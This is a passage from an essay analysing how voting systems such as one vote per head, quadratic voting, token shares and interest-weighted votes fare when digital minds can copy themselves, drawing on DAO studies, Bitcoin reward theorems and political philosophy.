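| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

Most of this saving comes from splitting the money across multiple wallets. In a single wallet, the $74,900 would have bought only about 1/259 of the votes needed at Uniswap.

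The recount assumes that other holders would have voted as they did, from their existing wallets. The researchers acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters. Holders usually vote only about 5% of a DAO's tokens, so turnout could rise a great deal. But even if the defenders cast 20 times as many votes, an attacker could match them at Uniswap for only about $1.5 million. Other holders could also split their tokens across wallets, which would remove the attacker's discount but return everyone to one vote per token.

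If Ada's copies earn enough to cover their own costs, as Hanson expects, she is in a stronger position than the attacker. The proportional limit exists only because each wallet costs something. If copies are free and can buy fractions of a vote, her total votes grow without limit, as the square root of the number of copies.

The most direct defence the researchers discuss is checking that each voter is a unique person. They think this could work if false credentials cost more than an attacker could gain, although they also suggest pairing quadratic voting with a second chamber. But Ada's copies would pass this check without false credentials, since each is a person. Fees that rise with the number of wallets would require officials to know which wallets belong together, and fees that rise with the number of copies would similarly require a register of lineages.

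### Why cooperation makes votes cheaper

People can avoid the squared price without using false names. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that a large voting bloc avoids it because its members hold their tokens separately. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, give an example in which one vote costs one cent. Two people who spend $42.13 each get about 130 votes together for $84.26, while one buyer would have to pay $168.52 for the same number. Someone with strong views therefore has a reason to pay friends, or even strangers, to buy votes for her side.

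Cooperation also changes how many votes people buy. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain $1,000 from a new bus stop, and each vote raises the chance of getting it by 0.2 percentage points. A vote is worth $2 to each neighbour, so each buys one. If they agree to act for the whole group, a vote is worth $20, because it helps all ten. Each neighbour then buys ten votes, and the group's total rises from 10 to 100.

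Weyl (2015) shows in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that, for the same total benefit, a group of *M* people who cooperate fully buys *M* times as many votes as its members would buy separately. This removes the protection that quadratic voting seemed to offer against 9,000 Adas who each lose a tenth as much from the night-time shutdown as their neighbours gain. They would narrowly lose if they acted separately, but together they would want to buy 9,000 times as many votes and would win easily if they could afford them.

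Fixed credit budgets prevent such a large increase in spending. If the Adas have identical priorities, they also gain nothing from coordinating their spending, because each would already have divided her credits in the way that is best for all of them. But fixed budgets still allow trades between people with different priorities.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a trade in a blockchain funding scheme. Two voters have equal budgets, and each cares only about their own project. With 100 credits each, they could each give their own project ten votes. If they both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14 votes. The gain grows with the number of partners. A hundred copies who each cared about a different question could all put one credit on every question, giving each question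 100 votes instead of ten. Copies can therefore gain from cooperating even after their interests diverge, as long as they still trust each other.

Copies that disagree can also save credits by cancelling their opposing votes. Georgescu and colleagues imagine five voters who would cast 7, 5 and 1 votes for a proposal and 9 and 1 against it. These votes cost 157 credits and produce a net three votes in favour. If one voter instead casts two votes in favour, another casts one and the rest abstain, the result is the same but the cost falls to five credits. A lineage that can rely on its members to keep such a deal could do this regularly and spend the saved credits on questions where they agree.

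### Are the effects of collusion small?

Weyl argues that collusion is usually a limited danger in large electorates. He estimates how many people would have to collude to do serious damage in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. The estimates below are for the most harmful kind of group, whose members all hold extreme views on the same side.

| Conditions | Colluders needed |
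|---|---|
| Nobody else expects collusion, and members keep their promises | about 3 to 7 |
| Nobody else expects it, but members may break their promises | nearly 100 |
| Other voters expect it and buy more votes in response | roughly 1,000 |

Weyl also considers one extreme voter who poses as many people. One or two dozen identities could be enough if nobody suspected the fraud, but the voter would need hundreds of thousands if everyone expected it. Weyl thinks schemes this large would be hard to hide from the authorities. These figures come from approximations and depend on how common extreme preferences are.

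Requiring a large number of members offers little protection by itself against copying, because Ada can reach even 250,000 with 18 doublings. She also doesn't have to find people who share her extreme views or risk approaching someone who might report her.

Copies may also be less tempted to break their promises. In the bus stop agreement, each neighbour pays $100 for ten votes that are worth only $20 to her. A neighbour who secretly bought only one vote would save $99 and lose $18 of expected benefit. Bostrom and Shulman describe copied AI systems that care about a shared goal and not about whose money pays for it. Copies like these would not be tempted to do this.

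A copy who wants money for herself could still be tempted to cheat, even if the other copies are exactly like her. Weyl's argument is therefore stronger for copies with separate bank accounts and ambitions. They might have agreed to cooperate before they became separate people, but the agreement would still need enforcing. Georgescu and colleagues recommend complete ballot secrecy, so that nobody can prove to a partner how they voted. Secrecy would make the agreement harder for self-interested copies to enforce, but copies who trust each other could still cooperate without proof.

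The response of other voters is a more dependable safeguard in the money version, because it doesn't matter to them whether the bloc consists of copies or strangers. If they see Ada's lineage growing, they can buy more votes. But they have to pay for those votes, and they may not be rich enough to keep up. In the credit version, 1,000 opponents with 100 credits each can cast at most 10,000 votes on a question, however alarmed they are, and they can't use those credits on other questions.

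Weyl also suggests outlawing collusion and rewarding those who report it. Such a law could catch a written agreement between strangers, but it would be harder to apply to copies who never discuss the vote, since each might predict the others' votes by asking what she would do in their place. If each then votes for what she sincerely wants, it is unclear what offence any of them has committed.

### Charging a lineage as one buyer

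If officials know who belongs to each lineage, they can remove the discount by charging for the lineage's combined votes. *New Online Communities* (2023) describes a partial precedent, a proposal by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen to give less weight to votes from people who belong to the same identifiable group.

The effect on copies depends on whether they cooperate. Suppose the ten people who want the bus stop are copies of one person. Together they would gain $10,000, so they should get ten votes if votes are to match total value. The next table assumes that when officials treat the copies as one buyer, the price of each further vote depends on how many votes the copies already have between them.

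| | Each copy charged separately | Lineage charged as one buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies act separately | 10 votes for $10 | 1 vote for $1 |
| Copies act together | 100 votes for $1,000 | 10 votes for $100 |

If the copies act together, charging the lineage as one buyer leads them to buy the right number of votes, while charging each copy separately leads them to buy ten times too many. But if the copies have grown apart and no longer cooperate, the single charge leads them to buy ten times too few, because each vote after the first costs more than the $2 it is worth to any one copy.

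Officials would therefore have to judge how closely a lineage cooperates, and its members would have a reason to seem more divided than they are. They could stage public quarrels, or cast a few votes against each other on questions they didn't care about. As in the lineage lottery, they would gain even more by hiding copies. In the credit version, one hidden copy with a new budget would double the lineage's votes from 10 to 20.

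Even a correct judgement would leave the copies paying more than other people. Ten strangers who each bought one vote for the bus stop would pay $1 each, while ten cooperating copies would pay $10 each for the same ten votes. In a lineage of 9,000, each member would pay 9,000 times as much as a stranger with the same interest who bought the same number of votes. The defence is that the strangers are not coordinating their purchases. If they were, they would get the discount that the copies have lost, so a fair rule would also have to charge parties, churches and families for cooperating.

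When votes are bought with money, a lineage charged as one buyer can still buy more votes as more of its members have something at stake, so copying increases its influence, but only in line with its total interests. With a single credit budget, copying brings no extra votes, because the lineage can never cast more than ten on a question. But this version also leaves out most of the harm to the copies, which quadratic voting was supposed to take into account. If the town votes on the night-time shutdown, 9,000 Adas who would each lose as much as a neighbour would gain have ten votes against the neighbours' 10,000, and the shutdown passes although it does nine times as much harm as good.

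The Adas would also need a way to share their ten votes. Suppose 6,000 of them oppose the shutdown and 3,000 support it. If they decided by internal majority, they would cast all ten votes against it. If each Ada instead had an equal fraction of the ten votes, about 6.7 would go against the shutdown and 3.3 for it. The lineage would still have only ten votes, and its minority could vote with the neighbours.

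## Can votes follow a quantity that copying leaves unchanged?

Officials can count a lineage as one voter only if they know who belongs to it. Allocating one vote per share doesn't require knowing this, because copying a voter creates no new shares.

Suppose each of the 1,001 original residents of Ada's town owns 100 divisible town shares, and each share carries one vote.

| Members of Ada's lineage | Votes for each Ada | Lineage's votes | Lineage's share |
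|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | about 0.011 | 100 | 0.1% |

This works only if the town doesn't give new shares to newcomers. If every new resident received 100 free shares, Ada would gain as much by copying herself as she does under one vote per head. Companies usually set a legal maximum on the number of shares they can issue, but the blockchain organisations known as DAOs often don't. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied 48 DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) and found that 30 set no limit on the total number of voting tokens. Eleven of these limit yearly growth, typically to 1–2%, but the other 19 can create any number of tokens.

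### Why votes must be proportional to shares

Let *f*(*x*) be the number of votes that *x* shares bring. Nobody gains by splitting a holding if, for all *x* and *y*,

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x* + *y*).

Nobody gains by merging two holdings if

*f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

Together, these conditions require *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Two shares must therefore bring twice as many votes as one, half a share must bring half as many, and so on for every fraction. Since votes are never negative, a larger holding never brings fewer votes than a smaller one, so the same proportion must also hold for irrational numbers of shares. The only possible rule is *f*(*x*) = *kx*, where *k* is the number of votes per share.

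To include people without shares, a town might give everyone one vote in addition to the votes from their shares. But then Ada's lineage would grow from 101 votes when she was alone to 9,100 when it had 9,000 members.

### A theorem about Bitcoin

So far we have assumed that each person's votes depend only on their own shares. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) prove a more general result about payments in Bitcoin. Bitcoin's *miners* use computers to guess the solution to a puzzle. The first to solve it adds the next block of transactions to the public record and collects a reward. A miner's expected reward is proportional to its computing power.

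Chen and colleagues consider every way of sharing one unit of reward according to the miners' computing power, and impose four conditions:

- Miners' names make no difference.
- The miners receive the whole reward.
- No miner gains by splitting its computing power among false names.
- No group can merge, share its reward in proportion to each member's computing power, and leave every member better off.

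They prove that only the proportional rule meets all four. Their argument is easiest to follow with three miners, who have three units, one unit and one unit of computing power:

1. If the large miner splits into three miners with one unit each, all five miners are alike, so each receives 1/5.
2. If the large miner received less than 3/5 before splitting, it would gain by splitting.
3. If it received more than 3/5, three one-unit miners would gain by merging into one large miner.
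4. It must therefore receive exactly 3/5, and the other two miners, who are alike, receive 1/5 each.

The full proof repeats this argument for any number of large miners.

Chen and colleagues contrast the proportional rule with two that reward miners in proportion to the square or the square root of their computing power. Suppose two small miners have one unit each and a large miner has two. The table shows how merging would change the small miners' combined reward, and how splitting in two would change the large miner's.

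| Rewards proportional to | Small miners separate | Small miners merged | Large miner whole | Large miner split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its square | 33% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Its square root | 59% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

If votes followed the square root of a holding, splitting the holding would gain votes. If they followed the square, Ada would lose votes by dividing her shares among her copies, but the lineage could avoid this by leaving all the shares with one member. It could also gain votes by pooling shares with other people.

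Similarly, Leshno and Strack (2020) show in *Bitcoin* that any system that keeps miners anonymous and gives them no incentive to consolidate or use false identities must pay rewards as Bitcoin does.

### From rewards to votes

The proof also works for votes if we treat the total number of votes as the reward and assume that everyone wants the largest possible share. But most people want votes to win decisions, and a decision can't be divided like money. A miner with 51% of the computing power can expect 51% of the rewards, whereas a shareholder with 51% of the votes wins every majority decision. Two shareholders with 26% each gain no votes by merging, but they can win every majority decision by agreeing to vote together.

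Splitting can also change a shareholder's bargaining power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) measures that power with the *Shapley–Shubik index*. A voter's index is the chance that their arrival gives a coalition enough votes to win when voters join it in random order.

Suppose three partners have two votes each and a decision needs all six. Each partner has one-third of the power. If one of them splits into two people with one vote each, four people now have a veto, and the two new people together hold half the power. But if a decision needs only five votes, the same split cuts their combined power from one-third to one-sixth.

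Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's power but, when there are many voters, can reduce it much more sharply. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) extends the analysis to several large voters who can each split into many identities. Their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes.

These changes in power matter if the copies bargain separately. If each can hold out for her own payment, two copies who each have a veto may get more than one would. But if the copies always vote together, dividing their shares cannot change any result, because they still add the same number of votes to the same side.

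Chen and colleagues' theorem also assumes that miners care only about their average reward. If miners dislike risk and the whole reward goes to one winner, then under any rule that ever pays anything, some miners can gain by splitting or merging. For example, two miners who each have a 10% chance of winning would rather merge, which gives each a 20% chance of half the reward. This helps to explain why most Bitcoin miners join pools, the largest of which had about 20% of the computing power in 2019. The problem disappears if every miner receives a fixed fraction of the reward. Votes per share also avoid it, because shareholders don't have to win their votes in a lottery.

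### What should the votes follow?

Town shares are an artificial example, but votes could follow something people already have. The table shows whether copying would increase the lineage's total.

| Quantity | When Ada copies herself | Later, as the copies earn |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Same, or lower after she pays for hardware | Rises with their savings |
| Land | Same | Rises if they buy land |
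| Taxes paid | Rises if there is a tax per person | Rises with their income |
| Computing power | Rises only if she adds hardware | Rises if they buy more |
| Running time | Rises only if she adds hardware | Rises if they pay for more |

**Money.** Dividing money among copies doesn't create more of it, but the copies can work. Suppose each original resident has $100,000, and Ada's 1,000 neighbours never save any more. If her lineage has 9,000 members who each save $10,000 a year, it will have more money than all the neighbours combined early in the second year. If each saves only $100 a year, that will take 111 years. If votes followed money, low wages would slow the lineage's gain in votes but not stop it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects almost all emulations to earn within about a factor of four of the cost of their hardware and utilities.

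Officials would also have to count everyone's money at the same moment. If they checked residents one at a time, the Adas could pass the same $100,000 from copy to copy and have it counted 9,000 times. Even a simultaneous count wouldn't prevent temporary purchases. Pahari and colleagues describe a user of the lending platform Aave who bought a large number of tokens and held them only long enough to vote on two proposals. Some DAOs prevent this by making voters lock up their tokens for a set period.

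**Land.** Copying cannot create land, so the lineage gains votes only if someone sells it land. But if votes were allocated by area, the Adas could buy cheap desert and outvote everyone in the town centre. Allocating votes by market value would make each vote cost them as much as it costs anyone else.

If votes follow **taxes paid**, the effect of copying depends on the tax. If everyone owes $100 a year, each copy immediately brings as many votes as any other taxpayer. Under a flat income tax, the lineage gains votes only when its total income rises. Under a progressive tax, splitting the same income among copies reduces the lineage's votes, much as squares do. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first $50,000 and 40% on the rest. One Ada who earns $200,000 pays $65,000, but four who earn $50,000 each pay $20,000 in total, so their votes fall by more than two-thirds. The Adas could recover those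 votes by assigning all the income to one member or by paying extra tax voluntarily.

**Computing power.** If votes followed the hardware people owned, Ada could gain votes by buying computers and leaving them switched off. Her human neighbours would have no votes unless officials decided how much computing power a brain counted as. Counting only the hardware that runs minds would exclude idle computers, but it would still give more votes to programs that needed more hardware to do the same thinking.

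### A tenth of the speed, a tenth of the vote?

Running time may be a better measure because it depends on how much life a mind experiences. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running at a tenth of normal speed experiences about five weeks in a calendar year. Schwitzgebel considers reducing the votes of slow duplicates in proportion to their speed, which would give this mind a tenth of a vote.

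Nobody could then gain votes by running many slow copies on hardware that could run one fast copy. But Ada could gain votes by buying more hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so the hardware needed to run ten Adas at normal speed could instead run one Ada at ten times that speed.

| Hardware | How Ada uses it | One vote per person | Votes by running time |
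|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for one Ada at normal speed | One Ada at normal speed | 1 | 1 |
| Enough for one Ada at normal speed | Ten Adas at a tenth of the speed | 10 | 1 |
| Enough for ten Adas at normal speed | Ten Adas at normal speed | 10 | 10 |
| Enough for ten Adas at normal speed | One Ada at ten times the speed | 1 | 10 |

If votes are allotted by running time and all 9,000 Adas run at normal speed, they get 90% of the total, the same as under one vote per head. Ada could also gain votes without copying herself, by running faster. Hanson expects emulations typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed, and at that speed one Ada would have as many votes as all 1,000 of her human neighbours.

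Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, but only with intrusive monitoring, because officials would need to know how fast every mind was running and for how long. Schwitzgebel points out that digital minds might pause or change speed at will. If officials measured speed only on election day, everyone would have a reason to run as fast as they could afford that day. Measuring it over the previous year would make gaining votes this way much more expensive.

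A participant in the thread *Ideas wanted* gives a reason to favour fast minds: an emulation running at ten times human speed spends 40 subjective years under a government elected for four. Another replies that favouring fast minds gives more power to the rich if people can buy speed. Slow minds could also object. A person who sleeps 16 hours a day has half as much waking life as one who sleeps eight, but nobody suggests halving her vote. Christiano bases his argument for an equal say on respect for people's political judgement, and hers deserves as much respect as anyone else's.

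### Rule by wealth

All five quantities give more votes to people who can afford more of them. If Ada owned 51% of the town's shares, she would win every majority vote whether or not she copied herself. A rule can prevent a lineage from gaining power by copying and still let its power depend on its wealth.

DAOs show how unequal token voting can be. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) lists five earlier studies that also found voting power highly concentrated. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), an analysis of 872 DAOs found that in 7.54% of them, insiders such as developers and administrators had enough votes, on average, to decide the outcome alone.

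Low turnout increases the influence of large holders. Thirty-six of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study require holders to register before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens. *DAO Decentralization* gives an example in which half of all tokens go unused and the smaller holders who vote favour a proposal two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat the proposal.

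Many holders even give up their votes for money. Curve, a DAO, pays dividends to people who lock up their tokens, and pays the most to those who lock them for four years. A service called Convex locks tokens for its customers and gives them a substitute they can sell at any time. The customers keep most of the dividends, but Convex gets the votes. When Pahari and colleagues collected their data, Convex held 53% of Curve's voting power.

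Passing votes to a more active holder can also concentrate power. Messias and Ide (2025) note in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that websites often list potential delegates in order of voting power, which helps those with the most votes attract more.

These figures describe digital wallets rather than people. One wallet may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers, and one person may have many wallets, so the true concentration could be lower or higher. Token holders are also mostly investors, so we can infer little from their turnout about how citizens would vote. But one vote per token makes votes exactly as unequal as holdings, whatever the turnout.

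### Equal shares that nobody can sell

To avoid rule by wealth, a town could give every resident 100 voting shares and forbid them to sell, lend or give away the shares, except to their own copies. Neither rich residents nor hard-working copies could buy more. Unlike the five quantities above, the number of shares would never grow through copying.

The exception for copies is necessary because without it, one Ada would keep all 100 votes and the other 8,999 would have none. Officials would have to check that each recipient was a copy, since a stranger could pose as one to receive shares that Ada had secretly sold. But Ada would have no reason to hide her copies, because an unknown newcomer would receive nothing. She would have a reason under a rule that gave each lineage one ticket or one credit budget, because every hidden copy that registered as a newcomer would give her lineage extra influence.

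But human children are newcomers too. A similar problem arose in Alaska after 1971, when the US Congress settled Native land claims partly by creating corporations with Native shareholders. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands § 1606*, each Native person enrolled in a region was to receive 100 shares in its corporation, but people born after 18 December 1971 did not automatically receive any. The settlement law, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 92–203* (1971), also came to deny votes on inherited shares to heirs who are neither Native nor descended from a Native person.

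The Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes the effect on one corporation, UIC, which has more than 3,000 shareholders. Its original shareholders received 100 shares each, while one younger man had only the ten he inherited from his mother. He and others said this denied their generation a full voice in electing the corporation's leaders.

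*Public Law 100-241* (U.S. Congress, 1988) lets existing shareholders decide whether to include people born after the cutoff, and when to end the limits on selling shares. But including more people reduces the existing shareholders' influence. If 3,000 original shareholders held 100 shares each and their corporation gave 100 shares to each of 3,000 younger people, every original shareholder's portion of the votes would fall by half. A White House file in the Reagan Library records the objection that free shares for latecomers would dilute the value of existing shares, and that limits on selling would reduce it further.

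Inheritance would give later generations some votes without creating new ones, but people would not keep equal shares. Suppose every couple divides its votes equally among its children, and children marry into families of the same size as their own. Starting from 100 votes per person, after three generations the descendants of one-child families have 800 votes each, while the descendants of ten-child families have 0.8. *Ideas wanted* proposes dividing voting power with each copy and includes children in this rule, so it would have a similar effect.

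The town could instead give 100 new shares to every newcomer, but then copying would multiply votes again. Shulman and Bostrom foresee the same problem with a universal basic income. If every digital mind received one, rapid copying would soon exhaust public funds, or force the payment below what a human needs to live on.

Giving new shares to children but not to copies would keep human generations equal and prevent acknowledged copies from adding votes. But it would also give Ada a reason to pass copies off as her children. If she did this with nine copies, her lineage would have 1,000 votes instead of 100.

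## Should votes follow how much a decision affects each voter?

Votes attached to property can give the most power to people whom a decision barely affects. If a town considers flooding a valley for a reservoir, a tenant there may lose her home but own no town shares, while the largest shareholder may notice only a lower water bill. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over any decision in proportion to their affected interests, meaning how much the decision changes how well their lives go. Strong feelings alone do not make an affected interest large, so a resident who hates the look of a wheelchair ramp has a smaller one than a resident who cannot enter the building without it.

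On this principle, equal votes are right only when a decision affects everyone about equally, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is roughly true of national elections. The principle also implies that everyone a decision affects should have a vote on it, including outsiders, and that no one else should. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes a dispute over outsiders' votes in Stockholm, where about 53% of the city's voters approved a congestion tax in 2006. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, whose residents often travelled into the city, held their own votes. Adding those votes to the city's would have produced a majority of about 52.5% against the tax.

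### The case for unequal votes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's first argument starts from equal respect, which Christiano also uses to defend an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when a decision affects people very unequally, equal votes let small interests override large ones, which disrespects the people with the most to lose.

They also appeal to autonomy, or control over one's own life. When a decision affects only one person, such as what she believes or where she lives, autonomy requires that she make it alone. When a decision affects several people, they have more control over their own lives if the people it affects most have the most power over it.

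*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three voters and three decisions. We can add numbers to the example. Suppose Ada has not yet copied herself, and she, Ben and Cleo each have a plan for a spare room in their shared house. The table shows how much each plan would improve or worsen each person's life.

| Plan | Ada | Ben | Cleo | One vote each | Votes weighted by affected interest |
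|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's workshop | +10 | −2 | −2 | fails, 1 to 2 | passes, 10 to 4 |
| Ben's darkroom | −2 | +10 | −2 | fails, 1 to 2 | passes, 10 to 4 |
| Cleo's music room | −2 | −2 | +10 | fails, 1 to 2 | passes, 10 to 4 |

If everyone has one vote, all three plans fail, although passing all three would make everyone better off by 6. Berndt Rasmussen describes a similar case in which a pub's customers vote on what to show on television, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. Each third of the customers loses the vote it cares about most, and nobody comes to the pub on the night.

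### A theorem about weighted majorities

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's remaining argument is about results. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's life goes if option *x* wins, and let *f* be a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. A society that tries to make the sum of everyone's *f*(*I*) as large as possible cares about well-being but gives priority to the worse off, since the same gain raises *f* more for someone who has little. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight

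|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, majority rule with these weights always ranks options in the same order as the sum. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo vote on whether to pay jointly for Cleo's medical treatment, and *f* is the square root.

| | Well-being without treatment | Well-being with treatment | Change | Square roots | Weight |
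|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 64 | 49 | −15 | 8 → 7 | 1 against |
| Ben | 100 | 81 | −19 | 10 → 9 | 1 against |
| Cleo | 1 | 16 | +15 | 1 → 4 | 3 for |

Cleo wins by 3 to 2. The square roots add up to 19 without the treatment and 20 with it, so the winning option has the higher sum. The votes for an option add up to what its supporters gain in *f*, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents lose, so it wins exactly when the total of *f* rises. If votes were weighted by the change in well-being itself, Cleo would lose by 15 to 34, and the option with the most total well-being would win.

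Weighting also prevents cycles. Under ordinary majority rule, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, which leaves no winner. Such a cycle cannot occur if every result follows a single numerical ranking.

These results depend on accurate weights, and the theorem requires a separate weight for each voter on each pair of options, which means 45 weights per voter when there are ten options. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who knew all these weights would still need to hold a vote, because the weights measure how much people stand to gain or lose but not which option they prefer. For example, officials may know that a new road matters a great deal to the people beside it without knowing which of them want it.

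### Equal totals and extra weight for the worse off

Angell and Huseby defend the simplest version of the principle, in which each person's weight depends only on how much the decision affects them, and compare it with two rivals.

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double voting*, hold that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, so they object to dual citizens voting in two countries. Ideally, each person would have the same total voting power and divide it among all the decisions that affect them. In the shared house, each person would put 10/14 of a vote on their own plan and 2/14 on each of the others. Every plan would then pass by about 0.71 to 0.29, just as it does with independent weights. The two rules differ when some people have more at stake overall. If every decision in the house affected Cleo ten times as much as Ada or Ben, an equal total would still give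 her no more voting power than either of them.

Angell and Huseby object that giving everyone equal total power treats votes as valuable in themselves, rather than as a means of controlling one's life. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and each falls in love with someone in Australia. France is more powerful than Sweden, so equalising power over the world would give Albert less say than Brita in Australian decisions, even though those decisions affect them equally.

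The other rival proposal is to give extra weight to the worse off, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow. Angell and Huseby interpret this as making a person's weight depend on how far that person falls short of what justice would give them. They object that a poor person whom a decision barely affects could then outweigh someone whose whole future depends on it. The theorem's formula does not work that way. If the treatment vote would raise Cleo's well-being only from 1 to 1.1, her weight would be about 0.05, far below Ben's.

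Another of their objections does apply to the formula. Someone has to choose *f*, which means deciding how much priority the worse off deserve. Citizens disagree about that, and the weights would settle it before anyone voted.

### What happens when Ada copies herself

Weighting votes by how much a decision affects each voter would block some ways of gaining votes by copying. Under quadratic voting, Ada's copies could help win a public contract that pays only the original Ada. Under this rule, their votes would have no weight because the result would not change their own lives.

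Most public decisions do affect the copies. If a decision affects each Ada as much as it affects each of the 1,000 other residents, the lineage's voting weight grows exactly as under one vote per head. A defender of the principle would accept this, since the copies have interests of their own. But Ada can also choose which decisions affect her copies, for example by housing them beside the route of a road she wants to stop.

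If each person gets the same total voting power, a group's power also grows with its head count, and copies with narrow interests have an advantage. Suppose the town makes ten decisions a year, and each of the 1,000 residents divides one vote evenly among them, so that each decision receives 100 votes. If Ada makes 101 copies who care about only one of the ten, they can put all their votes on it and win. Their narrow interests would give them no advantage under Angell and Huseby's rule, because having fewer interests does not increase a person's stake in any decision.

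Extra weight for the worse off can further increase the voting weight gained by copying, because new copies may start out poor. Suppose officials set each person's weight to the amount a decision would add to the square root of their money. Ada has $10,000 and would receive $2,100 from a new town grant, so her weight is √12,100 − √10,000 = 10. If she first divides her money and the grant equally among 100 copies, each has $100 and would receive $21. Each copy's weight is √121 − √100 = 1, so together they have 100. Dividing the same money and grant among *n* copies multiplies their total weight by √*n*, as dividing a budget of credits does in quadratic voting.

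Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure how well people's lives go rather than how much money they have. Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to need much less income than a human for the same standard of living, so this measure would give a copy no extra weight merely for having little money. But it would give extra weight to a copy whose life went badly, so a maker could gain votes by leaving her copies in misery.

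Stored copies could be a cheaper way to gain votes than poor ones. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want trustees to vote on behalf of people who cannot represent themselves, and a paused copy of Ada has an interest in whether anyone restarts her. If Ada were the trustee for her paused copies, she could gain votes by filling a disk with them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that the whole electorate should represent children's interests on the main political issues, so parents need no extra votes. If the electorate represented paused copies in the same way, Ada would gain no votes by storing them.

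### Do copies share their interests?

Copies may have some interests in common, and officials might try to count a common interest only once. Suppose a decision affects each Ada as much as each other resident, but a fraction *s* of each Ada's interest is shared with the whole lineage. If officials count that part once and the rest separately, *n* Adas have as much weight as

*s* + *n*(1 − *s*)

other residents. The table shows the lineage's share of the total weight.

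| Shared part of each Ada's interest | 1 member | 1,000 members | 9,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| Half | 0.1% | 33% | 82% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.1% | 9% | 47% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Unless the Adas share everything, the discount only delays them from outvoting the other residents. If they share nine-tenths, they need 9,992 members to do it instead of 1,001.

It is also hard to justify a discount merely because the Adas want the same thing. When two parents both want their child to be safe, each parent's interest counts in full. If the copies are separate persons, the same reasoning applies to them. Having similar experiences doesn't justify a discount either, since a factory whose noise gives 9,000 Adas a headache causes 9,000 separate headaches.

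A better reason for a discount is that copies can sometimes stand in for one another. Suppose a decision would delete one Ada out of 9,000. She would lose all her future experiences, as anyone would, but the other copies could finish her book and look after her friends. If a life goes better when its projects succeed, she may lose less than a human who dies with nobody to continue the work. How much less depends on the theory of well-being and on how far the copies have diverged. The discount would disappear if the decision threatened the whole lineage, because no Ada would remain to take over.

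Officials would have to work out separately for each decision how much the Adas' interests overlap, and the Adas could reduce that overlap by living in different districts, joining different pension funds and starting different books.

### Minds that outweigh others without copying

A single mind could also outweigh the town. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to support them all. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status than humans, so each of its interests counts for more, even if those interests are no stronger than ours.

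Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways to make a super-beneficiary. It might run faster, so that it lives more subjective years in each calendar year. Its designers might remove the boredom that dulls human pleasures, or give it pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much. Evolution therefore favored the capacity for extreme pain more strongly than the capacity for extreme pleasure, but engineers would not have to keep that imbalance.

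Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang point out in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* that weighting votes by interest is like duplicating each voter in proportion to that interest. If a decision affected one mind 9,000 times as much as it affected each of the other residents, that mind would have the same voting power as 9,000 Adas, and limits on copying would not prevent this.

Not every super-beneficiary would gain votes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. It is very easy to satisfy, but no town budget would affect it. Priority for the worse off would also limit the votes of minds that are already extremely happy. If votes follow the change in the square root of wellbeing, a mind that rises from 10,000 to 10,100 gets only about ten times the weight of a neighbour who falls from 100 to 99, although its gain is 100 times the neighbour's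 loss.

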